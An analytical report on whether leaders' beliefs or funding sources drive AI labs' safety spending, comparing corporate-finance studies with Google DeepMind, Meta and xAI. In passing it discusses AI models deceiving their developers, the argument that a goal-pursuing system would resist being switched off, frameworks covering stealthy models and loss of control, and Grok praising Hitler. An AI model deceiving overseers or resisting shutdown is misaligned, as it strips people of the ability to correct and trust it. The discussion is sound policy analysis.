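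The higher figure, 30%, is probably closer to a ceiling than a best guess, because comparing executives with their predecessors credits them with nearly every lasting company-specific change during their tenure. For instance, ChatGPT's success changed what customers and regulators wanted from OpenAI, and this method would attribute much of the resulting change in safety practice to Sam Altman. Even by this method, the conditions that executives inherited explained slightly more, at 33.8%.

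The same study modestly supports the idea of managerial discretion. Chief executives who inherited plenty of slack accounted for 32.9% of the variation, compared with 27.0% for those who inherited little. The gap between high-discretion and low-discretion industries was about the same size.

The mover method comes from Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), which studied decisions closer to the core of a business. They followed just over 500 top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies, across about 600 large US firms between 1969 and 1999. They first predicted a company's decisions from its usual behaviour, the year and its finances, then added a term for each executive and checked how much the prediction improved.

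For R&D spending, the decision most like a safety research budget, the model's fit rose from 78% to 83%. Chief executives alone raised it by one point, and the rest came from finance chiefs and other senior executives, such as division heads. For an AI lab, this suggests that the head of research's beliefs could matter as much as the chief executive's. The pattern may be different for financial performance, where Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, found that other members of the top team mattered less than the chief executive.

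Some or all of these effects could be chance. A company's results vary from year to year, so two equally capable executives with identical views will still have different averages, and a model with a term for each executive will attribute the difference to them. Quigley and Graffin, in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (2017), note that estimates of the CEO effect on financial performance are most often near 15%. They were responding to Markus Fitza, who had argued that only 3.9% to 5.0% could be distinguished from chance. Fitza's rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2016), maintained that the effect is mostly due to chance.

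Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) cast further doubt on the mover method in *Revisiting managerial “style”*. They repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. When they randomly assigned executives to companies where the executives had never worked, the made-up careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, used simulations to show that this test can mislead when few people change companies, because shuffled data can then fit well even if executives matter. He recommends testing each dataset separately. Bertrand and Schoar's five points for R&D are therefore an unreliable estimate of leaders' influence, but the random-assignment result doesn't show that leaders have none.

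### Who chose the leader?

Even if companies really do spend differently under different leaders, the leaders may not be the cause. A board that wants to cut costs will hire a cost-cutter, and the cuts will then look like the new executive's personal style. In an AI lab, investors who want faster releases could install a chief executive who sincerely believes the risks are small. That leader's beliefs would predict the safety budget, even though the investors' wish for faster releases led to both the appointment and the budget.

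Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared departures driven by boards with departures that had outside causes, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. Company policies changed no more than usual after departures with outside causes. Policies changed by abnormally large amounts after board-driven departures, and by more when the company probably had a deeper pool of candidates. The researchers concluded that leaders' styles affect companies, but that boards anticipate the effect when they hire.

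Wernicke and colleagues ran a similar check for CSR, using 359 leadership changes that had outside causes, and the chief executives' share barely fell, from 29.8% to 26.9%. The results may differ because CSR is more optional than the investment and financing decisions that Fee and colleagues probably had in mind. A death or retirement makes only the timing of a change accidental, and the board still picks the successor, so this check reduces the worry about selection without removing it.

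### What carries over to AI labs

CSR is cheap compared with what safety work could cost a frontier lab. The $59.5 million a year associated with a leader having a daughter is less than a thousandth of the $70.7 billion in commitments that Anthropic has due within a year. A leader can spend that much on a personal value without investors caring much. Investors would care more about giving up a tenth of the lab's R&D chips, so leaders probably have less freedom over safety computing than these studies imply for CSR. Small safety teams and outside testing are more comparable to CSR.

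Beliefs about AI risk also differ from political values because they are partly predictions, so they can change with new evidence, but also with convenience. A leader whose lab has to release quickly to raise its next round has a motive to conclude that quick releases are safe. Funding would then shape the belief. Chin and colleagues reduced this problem by using donations that executives made before they took over, which is another reason to judge AI leaders by what they said and did before they had a lab to finance.

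These statistical methods are hardly usable on AI labs. They need many companies and many changes of leader, but founders or co-founders still run Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Bertrand and Schoar point out that if an executive never leaves a company, the executive's effect can't be separated statistically from the company's. Dario Amodei moved from a senior research job at OpenAI to Anthropic, but he co-founded Anthropic, so it had no earlier leader to compare him with.

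When a founder runs a lab, it is less likely that a board picked the leader to suit itself. But investors decided which founders to back at the independent labs. Founders who wanted to spend far more on safety than investors would accept may have failed to raise enough money to build a frontier model, and would then be missing from any comparison of today's labs.

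## How could the source of a lab's money set the safety budget?

Investors help decide which founders get to run a frontier lab. According to the funding argument, a lab's funding also sets its safety budget, even when the founder sincerely fears catastrophe. The budget could depend on how much spare money the lab has, how soon funders want results, what control rights they hold and, for a lab inside a larger company, the parent's power to shelter or disrupt it.

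These channels don't consistently favour either labs owned by a large company or independent ones. Google can use its search profits to pay for safety research that will never earn anything, so Google DeepMind should be able to afford more of it than a lab that depends on outside capital. But a parent company's executives can also quickly merge their lab into a product division without persuading anyone outside the company. An independent lab usually has to go back to investors every year or two, and its leaders may put off safety work that would slow them down before the next round. Some of its investors may have bought shares because of its safety mission, though, and they would object to cuts.

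Mission-minded investors probably lose influence as a lab grows, because in each new round the lab sells shares to whoever can pay for them. In a hypothetical example, such investors own 40% of a lab, which then raises four more rounds and sells a fifth of the company to new investors each time. If the early investors buy no more shares, they end up with about 16%.

Sorting the nine labs by funding source explains almost none of the difference in their grades, but funding could still matter a great deal, because parent companies and outside investors can each push safety investment up or down. A better test is whether safety changes when a company's funding changes, and researchers have run this test in several other industries.

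### Slack

Suppose again that a lab has 100 blocks of computing power for R&D. Its leader would like to spend five of them on safety, and a more worried leader would spend ten. If the lab needs 97 blocks to keep up with its competitors, either leader can spend only three on safety, despite their different beliefs.

The broader slack-resources theory is that companies invest in things like community programmes when good results leave them with money to spare. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, tested it on 469 large US companies. Those with higher profits in 1989 had better social ratings in 1990. But companies with better ratings in 1990 also tended to have higher profits in 1991, which fits a rival theory that good managers do well at both. Waddock and Graves thought that profits and social performance probably help each other. They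 also warned that some companies might do just enough to look responsible.

The economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman came closer to showing cause and effect in 2012 by studying the internet bubble of the late 1990s. The bubble made it easier for companies that had been short of capital to raise money, and for a while their social responsibility scores rose relative to those of companies that had never been short. The AI boom has also made it easy for the leading labs to raise capital, so some of their current safety spending may last only as long as the boom.

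Airlines provide a more direct measure of safety, because accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986 and checked whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981 to 1986, that would be 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

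The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, so it doesn't simply reflect a difference between well-run and badly run airlines. It seemed strongest for small carriers, and she found no clear effect for the largest. She suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied workplace injuries at 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Debt could be a symptom of some other problem, so they also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety.

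| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated change in injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| In 2004 a US tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | Those whose parent had foreign profits | 8.7% lower |
| In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped refinancing many companies' debts | Those whose parent had a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% higher |
| Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% lower when cash flow rose |

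The estimates are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets. The real shocks were roughly a third of that size, so injuries probably changed by only a few per cent. The credit crisis is the weakest of the three tests, because injury trends at the affected workplaces already differed from the comparison group's. Still, injuries changed in the predicted direction after all three unrelated events, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

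Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is especially vulnerable to cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify it to investors. Both points apply even more strongly to research on loss of control, which aims to prevent an accident that has never happened.

Extra money doesn't necessarily reach every kind of safety work either. Melo (2012), in *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, studied 624 listed US companies from 2001 to 2007 and found that better financial results led to better social performance, but that companies put the extra money into particular areas. A lab with money to spare might fix the problems its customers complain about without spending more on long-term safety research.

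### Time horizon

A larger model can bring in revenue within months, whereas research on controlling future models may not pay off for years, if ever. Funders who want quick returns will therefore probably push a lab towards the larger model.

Some of the evidence on time horizons comes from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces in the four years before and after buyouts of 244 listed US companies, using similar workplaces at other companies as a control. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0%.

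The fall was larger at companies that had probably been under pressure for short-term profits, such as those followed by many stock analysts or owned by shareholders who traded often. This may be because leaving the stock market let managers plan further ahead, though the researchers call any such conclusion speculative. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's recent listing could make its long-term safety research harder to protect.

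Private equity had the opposite effect on nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit US homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. After a buyout, homes tended to shift towards healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and distance appears unrelated to how ill they are, so the researchers used distance to correct for this shift. With the correction, going to a home owned by private equity raised short-term mortality by 11%. Without it, the increase appeared to be about 2%.

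After the buyouts, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes also employed more registered nurses, and some patients may have benefited slightly.

The two results probably differ because of who gains when safety improves. Owners of the companies that Cohn and colleagues studied benefited from fewer injuries. Inspectors cited their workplaces for fewer violations, and companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for owners to sell. Nursing homes get 75% of their revenue from the government, and their patients often can't judge the quality of care, so a home can cut staff without losing much income.

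AI labs do some safety work that customers can judge and some that they can't. Business customers notice when a model leaks their data or deletes their files, so impatient funders may well want a lab to fix those faults. Research on how a future model might deceive its developers is more like nursing care, because customers can't judge it.

Financial targets, like deadlines, can affect safety. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, he found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that higher profits go with fewer accidents. One explanation for Madsen's result is that a small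 saving on maintenance matters most to managers who are just short of their target. A lab that is close to the revenue figure it promised investors may be under more pressure to cut safety spending than one that has already missed it badly.

### Control rights

Funders with votes or contractual powers can change a safety budget even when the company has plenty of cash. Loans usually come with conditions called covenants, and a lender gains influence over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the cost-cutting pressure after such breaches made workplaces less safe. Earlier research had mostly emphasised the benefits of creditors monitoring companies.

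Pressure from shareholders also seems to reduce optional spending. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compares companies where shareholder proposals to strengthen oversight of managers narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the vote. Measures of corporate social responsibility grew more slowly where the proposals passed.

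The same study used a 2003 cut in US dividend tax, which increased the after-tax value of managers' own shares. Companies whose managers owned a moderate stake cut back on social responsibility more than those whose managers owned very little. This suggests that some managers had supported good causes partly because other people were paying. An investor could likewise see a lab's research on human extinction as the chief executive's hobby and vote to end it.

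However, outside shareholders don't have the deciding votes at most of the leading labs. They lack them at both Anthropic and xAI, whose safety grades are far apart, so shareholders' votes can't explain that gap. Funders can still attach conditions to new money, as some of OpenAI's backers have done, or refuse to provide it.

### What a parent company adds

Cohn and Wardlaw's oil price test is some of the best evidence that a parent company's profits can make an unrelated part of its business safer. They studied oil producers' workplaces other than the oil and gas sites themselves. Higher oil prices made the parent companies richer, and injuries at these other workplaces fell. The test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies, so the result may not apply widely.

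The same link exposes a lab's safety budget to its parent's financial troubles. Google DeepMind or Meta could hire more safety researchers when advertising sales rise and lose them when sales fall, even though the danger from AI hasn't changed. Being part of a larger company doesn't guarantee protection from losses, since xAI's parent, SpaceX, was losing money in mid-2026.

A parent can also reorganise its lab without changing the budget. For example, it could make a safety team report to the head of a product division instead of the head of research. The team would keep the same staff and chips, but its new manager would have sales targets to meet. Studies that follow cash flow can't detect this change, even though the team would have lost much of its decision authority.

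### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The harms in these studies fell on the companies' own workers or customers, and the companies bore some of the cost. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury cost a company about $99,000, including lost productivity and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Companies that were short of cash were therefore passing up safety investments that might have paid for themselves. When they got more cash, they had a selfish reason to spend some of it on safety.

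Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who have no dealings with the lab, so a lab that spent a billion dollars on lowering that risk would pay the whole cost but receive only a small part of the benefit. A shortage of money could force any lab to cut safety research, but extra money would increase it only if the leaders, or someone with power over them, wanted more. The studies of airlines and workplaces therefore probably overstate how much more a lab would spend on safety just because it became richer.

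Regulators also set minimum standards for airlines and workplaces, and inspectors check compliance. Profitable and struggling airlines must meet the same maintenance rules, which limits how much their safety can differ. Rules on how much safety work AI labs must do are much newer and looser, so differences in money or beliefs could produce larger differences between labs than Rose found between airlines.

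AI also lacks a long accident record. Rose had 726 annual records from 35 airlines, which averaged about 1.3 accidents a year each. Earlier studies with smaller samples had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, most of them a few years old, and people disagree about which AI incidents count as accidents, so an effect as large as the one Rose found would not show up in their records. If a lab halved its safety research, its investors and outside researchers would probably not see the result in the number of accidents for years.

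### Do labs with huge cash reserves still lack slack?

The richest labs could easily afford more safety staff. Hiring 500 more safety researchers at $2 million each per year would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held in October 2026. A shortage of cash can't be keeping safety teams at the leading labs from growing, though a shortage of qualified people might be.

Computing power and time are harder to spare. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that when world metal prices rose, US metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules. Stopping work to make a mine safer costs more in lost output when metal is expensive. Events that gave mines more cash without raising the value of their output reduced injuries.

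The AI boom gives labs more cash and also raises the cost of slowing down. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, delaying it three months for safety testing would cost the lab $600 million. If demand grew fivefold, the same delay would cost $3 billion, however much cash the lab has. In the mines, the higher cost of lost output generally outweighed the benefit of extra cash. If AI labs are similar, a boom could leave them able to hire more safety researchers but less willing to delay a release.

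Cash reserves may also be the wrong measure of slack. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, injuries rose with the company's debt but had no relation to how much cash it held. In the two private equity studies, injuries fell less after buyouts that left companies with more debt, and nursing home care declined mainly in homes with higher financial liabilities.

A lab's long-term contracts for computing power resemble debt, because the lab generally has to pay whether or not its revenue grows as planned. Anthropic's commitments are several times its cash, so its leaders may feel more financial pressure than one would expect from its bank balance. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have parent companies that can pay such bills from advertising revenue, so a difference in spare money is unlikely to explain why those two labs treat safety differently.

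## Why do Google DeepMind and Meta differ when both live on advertising profits?

Comparing Google DeepMind with Meta's AI lab comes closer to holding funding fixed than comparing any other pair of labs, because advertising pays for both. Yet the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind well above Meta in July 2026, and the gap was much wider in some areas than in others.

| Measure | Google DeepMind | Meta |
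|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C- |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ |
| Technical safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 40 | 9 |
| Grants for outside safety researchers | $5 million to $15 million a year | No dedicated programme found |

The paper count comes closest of these to measuring investment. It covers only work that could help avert large-scale harm, such as methods for supervising very capable models. Google DeepMind published more than four times as many such papers as Meta, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only about 1.6 times as much computing power, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Secrecy probably doesn't either, because Meta's researchers published freely on other subjects.

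### The terms of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's founders worried about AI risk before Google bought the company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

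When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders wanted safety terms as well as money. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement during the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, and one source said that all three founders sat on the board. Buyers normally gain control rights, but here the seller kept control of its most valuable future product. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, though, and the board's membership was still secret in 2019.

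DeepMind's founders also had some choice of parent company. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted to buy DeepMind for Facebook. Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3-D printing, and Zuckerberg seemed as excited about those as about AI. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg wasn't serious about AI and sold to Google for £400 million. DeepMind's funding source therefore depended partly on its founders' beliefs, although Hassabis was testing Zuckerberg's commitment to AI, not to safety.

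For several years Google paid heavily and interfered little. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and Mallaby puts Google's spending on its London research at nearly $1 billion a year. Hodson thought DeepMind was lucky that Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran its parent company, Alphabet, was sympathetic. Alphabet had already put another loss-making business, Google Fiber, on hold. Page stepped down at the end of 2019.

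Alphabet's funding of DeepMind held up better than DeepMind's independence. DeepMind's health division had a panel of outside experts to review its work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which soon absorbed DeepMind's main health team, and the panel closed. DeepMind's managers then negotiated for more autonomy, suggesting a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those that non-profits use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and gave the job of reviewing DeepMind's work to an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021).

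In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. By then he was racing competitors, and when Mallaby asked how he felt about the success of ChatGPT, he answered, "this is war". Hassabis had said that the 2014 sale ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology, but in February 2025 he co-wrote the post introducing Google's revised AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons.

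All 40 safety papers date from after DeepMind's bid for autonomy failed, when its founders had lost most of the formal protection they had bargained for. The lab's safety research evidently didn't depend on that protection. It probably continued because the people running the lab still wanted it and because it cost Google very little.

### Whose beliefs count at Google?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent, Google, talk about AI risk very differently. Hassabis has compared it to climate change and called deception by AI models "incredibly dangerous". Pichai told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In separate interviews with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be, while Pichai stressed the benefits of AI that improves itself.

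Hassabis and his colleagues appear to decide what the lab studies. In 2025 the lab described two review bodies, an AGI Safety Council led by Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. Legg and Ibrahim had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In April 2025 the lab's safety researchers published a long plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. To guard against a model with the wrong goals, they proposed better training, along with security measures that would limit the damage if training failed. Before deployment, developers would have to argue from evidence either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards would catch it.

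When a decision could cost Google sales, the outcome fits Pichai's outlook better. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The second version said only that it might do so, and the third contains no such commitment. Over the same period, the framework expanded to cover more dangers. The April 2026 version covers harmful manipulation, models that can act stealthily or recognise their own situation, and risky uses inside the company.

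Nobody outside Google knows who removed the pause commitment, so we can't conclude that Hassabis is responsible for the research plan and Pichai for the dropped promises. Hassabis has said that he would support a pause, but the Institute notes that AI companies always make such support conditional on their competitors stopping too. He may think a lone pause is pointless. The safest reading is that the lab head's beliefs shape safety work that costs the parent company little, but have less influence, or none that outsiders can detect, once a delay would cost a lot of money.

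### What LeCun and Zuckerberg believed, and what Meta funded

At Meta, both Yann LeCun, the lab's best-known scientist, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, were sceptical of existential risk from AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and was the company's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025. He set out his main argument in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that people fear intelligent machines will want to dominate because human intelligence came with a drive for power. But evolution produced that drive, they argued, and machines didn't evolve, so they have no reason to share it.

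People who worry about loss of control usually reply that a machine needs no such drive. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving the goal. The disagreement is about whether engineers can build capable systems that accept correction, and LeCun thinks they can. He also thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence, and has compared worrying now about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. On that view, most current research on controlling future models is about the wrong kind of system.

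Zuckerberg's scepticism is narrower. In 2017 he called doomsday predictions about AI "pretty irresponsible", but in a 2024 interview he agreed that it makes sense to worry about bioweapons. He said that the thought of an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI kept him up at night. He called deception by models one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see. Later that year he argued that releasing models openly was safer, because many people could inspect them and no single company would hold all the power.

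Meta funded safety work in line with those opinions. It built tools such as Llama Guard, a model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In 2023 it published none of the extreme-risk research that the Institute counts, while Google DeepMind published 13 papers. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the division building generative AI products, where they reported to managers with products to ship.

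A shortage of money can't explain the difference. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, lost $16.1 billion in 2023, and a few dozen safety researchers would have cost less than 1% of that. Zuckerberg was willing to lose that much on a technology he believed in, despite loud criticism from shareholders. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison for the influence of leaders' beliefs, because a leader with plenty of money to spare chose to spend it on something else.

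Zuckerberg made the large decisions at Meta. LeCun's opinions made him a convenient symbol of the company's attitude, but his part in these choices is easy to exaggerate. He stopped managing the research lab day to day in 2018, and a separate product group later built Meta's main models.

### Did new leaders change Meta's safety work?

In mid-2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. LeCun left that November. The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up in nine months. Advertising revenue funded the reorganisation, the rebuild and the new model.

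Meta's standing on safety rose over the same months. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed the company sixth of eight in the Institute's ranking. Its score rose from 1.10 then to 1.32 in July 2026, which put it fourth of nine. The gain equals about four small grade steps, such as D to D+, spread over six domains. Meta overtook xAI and Z.ai, whose grades both fell, but its new D+ would have beaten their old Ds anyway. Some of the gain may come from disclosure, since Meta answered the Institute's survey this time, after being the only American company that hadn't.

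Meta published a new safety framework on the day it released Muse Spark. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a more rigorous version of Meta's original framework. The new framework adds loss of control to the risks Meta will assess, with two scenarios in which the means of controlling a model fail. Meta promises a preparedness report with each major release and a public specification of how its models should behave, including that they should accept shutdown.

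The same revision removed Meta's firmest promises. Under the old framework, Meta had to stop work on a model that reached its critical threshold and withhold one that reached its high threshold. Now it can develop or deploy such models with mitigations. Google DeepMind dropped its own pause commitment at roughly the same time, so the two labs now have nearly the same position on the promise that could have cost them most, even though Google DeepMind's leaders are worried about AI risk and Meta's are sceptical of it.

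Meta has already applied the new rules to a model. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the July version reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of mitigations and released the model after judging the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, a judgement that no outside body had to agree with.

New leaders are one plausible cause of the improvement. A few months before he joined Meta, Wang co-wrote a paper on superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They warned that rogue actors could use such systems to engineer bioweapons. The paper is fair evidence of what Wang believed because he wrote it before taking the job. He also seems to have brought people with him. The contact for the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*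 (2026) is Summer Yue, who had been a research leader at Scale AI.

But Wang works for Zuckerberg, whose votes still control the company, so the change at Meta happened under the same controlling leader. Zuckerberg's own language had shifted by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks of superintelligence and careful about what it released openly. He may have hired Wang because his own opinions were changing, or adopted some of Wang's afterwards.

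Approaching legal deadlines are another plausible cause. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also protects employees who warn that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Meta told the Institute that it was drafting a protocol for employees to report such dangers, which it described in nearly identical words. Lawyers preparing for compliance would use that wording whatever their chief executive believed about extinction risk. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, to keep a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

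The law can't be the whole explanation, because xAI faced the same law and its grade fell. The law also doesn't cover every kind of safety work. Meta and Google DeepMind are only a third of a grade apart on safety frameworks, which the law requires, but a full grade apart on existential safety, where the reviewers mostly rewarded research and Meta still gets an F.

Meta's models also became more dangerous. Its earlier Llama models had met "a middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and a company whose models trail its competitors' can reasonably say that its releases add little risk. Muse Spark was competitive with the leading models on many benchmarks (Kahn, 2026), so the same attitude to risk would now call for more testing. The new leaders and the stronger model arrived together, which makes it hard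 to separate their effects on Meta's investment in safety.

Legal pressure probably explains most of the new documents and their timing. Wang and the people he hired better explain the work that no law required, such as answering the survey, paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk, and publishing three extreme-risk papers in the first five months of 2026, up from one in all of 2025. The increase in papers is weak evidence of their influence, though, since Meta published five in 2024 under the old leadership.

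Meta's money came from the same source throughout, so the source can't explain the improvement. But Meta did increase its spending on AI. Kahn reported that it had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the new unit, and some of the extra safety work may simply have come with a much bigger lab.

### Other differences between the two companies

Meta builds AI mainly for people who use its social apps, while Google also sells Gemini to businesses, which ask harder questions about security before they buy. The companies therefore face different complaints. Reviewers marked Meta down for children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding, but that record reflects how Meta runs its social networks more than its AI lab's research budget. This affects their Risk Assessment grades much less, and Google DeepMind is well ahead there too.

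Meta also released the weights, or trained numerical values, of its Llama models so that anyone could download and alter them. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers, and users can train the safeguards out of it. Some safety spending that makes sense for Google's main Gemini models would have been wasted on Llama. Muse Spark is closed, although Zuckerberg has promised new open models. The Institute scores companies partly on whether they prevent users from removing safeguards in this way, so closing the model may have raised Meta's score without any change in how much its leaders cared about safety.

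Google also has a longer history of safety research. DeepMind's safety researchers were publishing by 2017, and an established team keeps producing papers and training new staff, while Meta has had to recruit one in a very expensive market. But DeepMind had an early safety team partly because its founders worried about AI in 2010, so adjusting for this head start when comparing the labs would remove some of the effect of their beliefs.

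## Why has xAI invested little in safety when Elon Musk warns of AI risk?

xAI is the hardest case for the argument that leaders' beliefs set safety investment. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, yet reviewers gave his lab about half the score of Meta, whose leaders were sceptical of the danger. Either his beliefs don't drive what xAI spends, or "he thinks AI is dangerous" is too crude a description of them.

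### What Musk has said

Musk's position in the industry changed several times while he was giving these warnings.

| Date | What he said or did | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" | Ran no AI lab |
| August 2017 | Called AI "vastly more risk than North Korea" | Co-founder and main funder of OpenAI |
| March 2018 | Said AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Had just left OpenAI's board |
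| March 2023 | Signed the open letter calling for a pause | Four months from launching xAI |
| March 2025 | Put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20% | Ran xAI |
| April 2026 | Told a court that AI "could kill us all" | Suing OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Said the risk was "not zero" but that he looked on the bright side | SpaceX, xAI's owner, had just gone public |
| September 2026 | Called the danger "very significant at this point" | Commenting on warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff |

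The 2014, 2018 and 2025 statements appear in IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), and Fortune (2023) reproduced the 2017 one. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) covered the court case. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quoted the September remark.

It is unclear whether Musk still holds the 10% to 20% estimate. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him about it twice in July 2026, he didn't repeat the number and at one point talked about the heat death of the universe instead, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In September, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him the same range, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

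Musk's attitude to the danger has clearly changed, though. He told Minton Beddoes that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum. He expected abundance for everyone as the likeliest result, so he thought people would probably be wrong to press a "stop button" even if they had one. He also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. When she asked whether he would board a rocket with the same odds of exploding, he said yes, if nothing could be done about it. He added that all anyone can do is lower the probability of the bad outcome, which is what safety work is supposed to do.

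### What xAI has done

When xAI launched in July 2023, it listed only one adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety?* found only one member of the founding team, Tony Wu, among the signatories of the centre's statement on extinction risk.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot, without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the model card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, more than a month later, according to The Verge's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*. Grok also praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, the week Grok 4 was released. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", while acknowledging that he worked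 for a competitor (Storyboard18, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*).

xAI lost two co-founders within a day of each other in February 2026. One was Wu, and the other was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Half of the 12 founders had now gone, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted, though nobody has established why all of them left. Musk described some of the departures as a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

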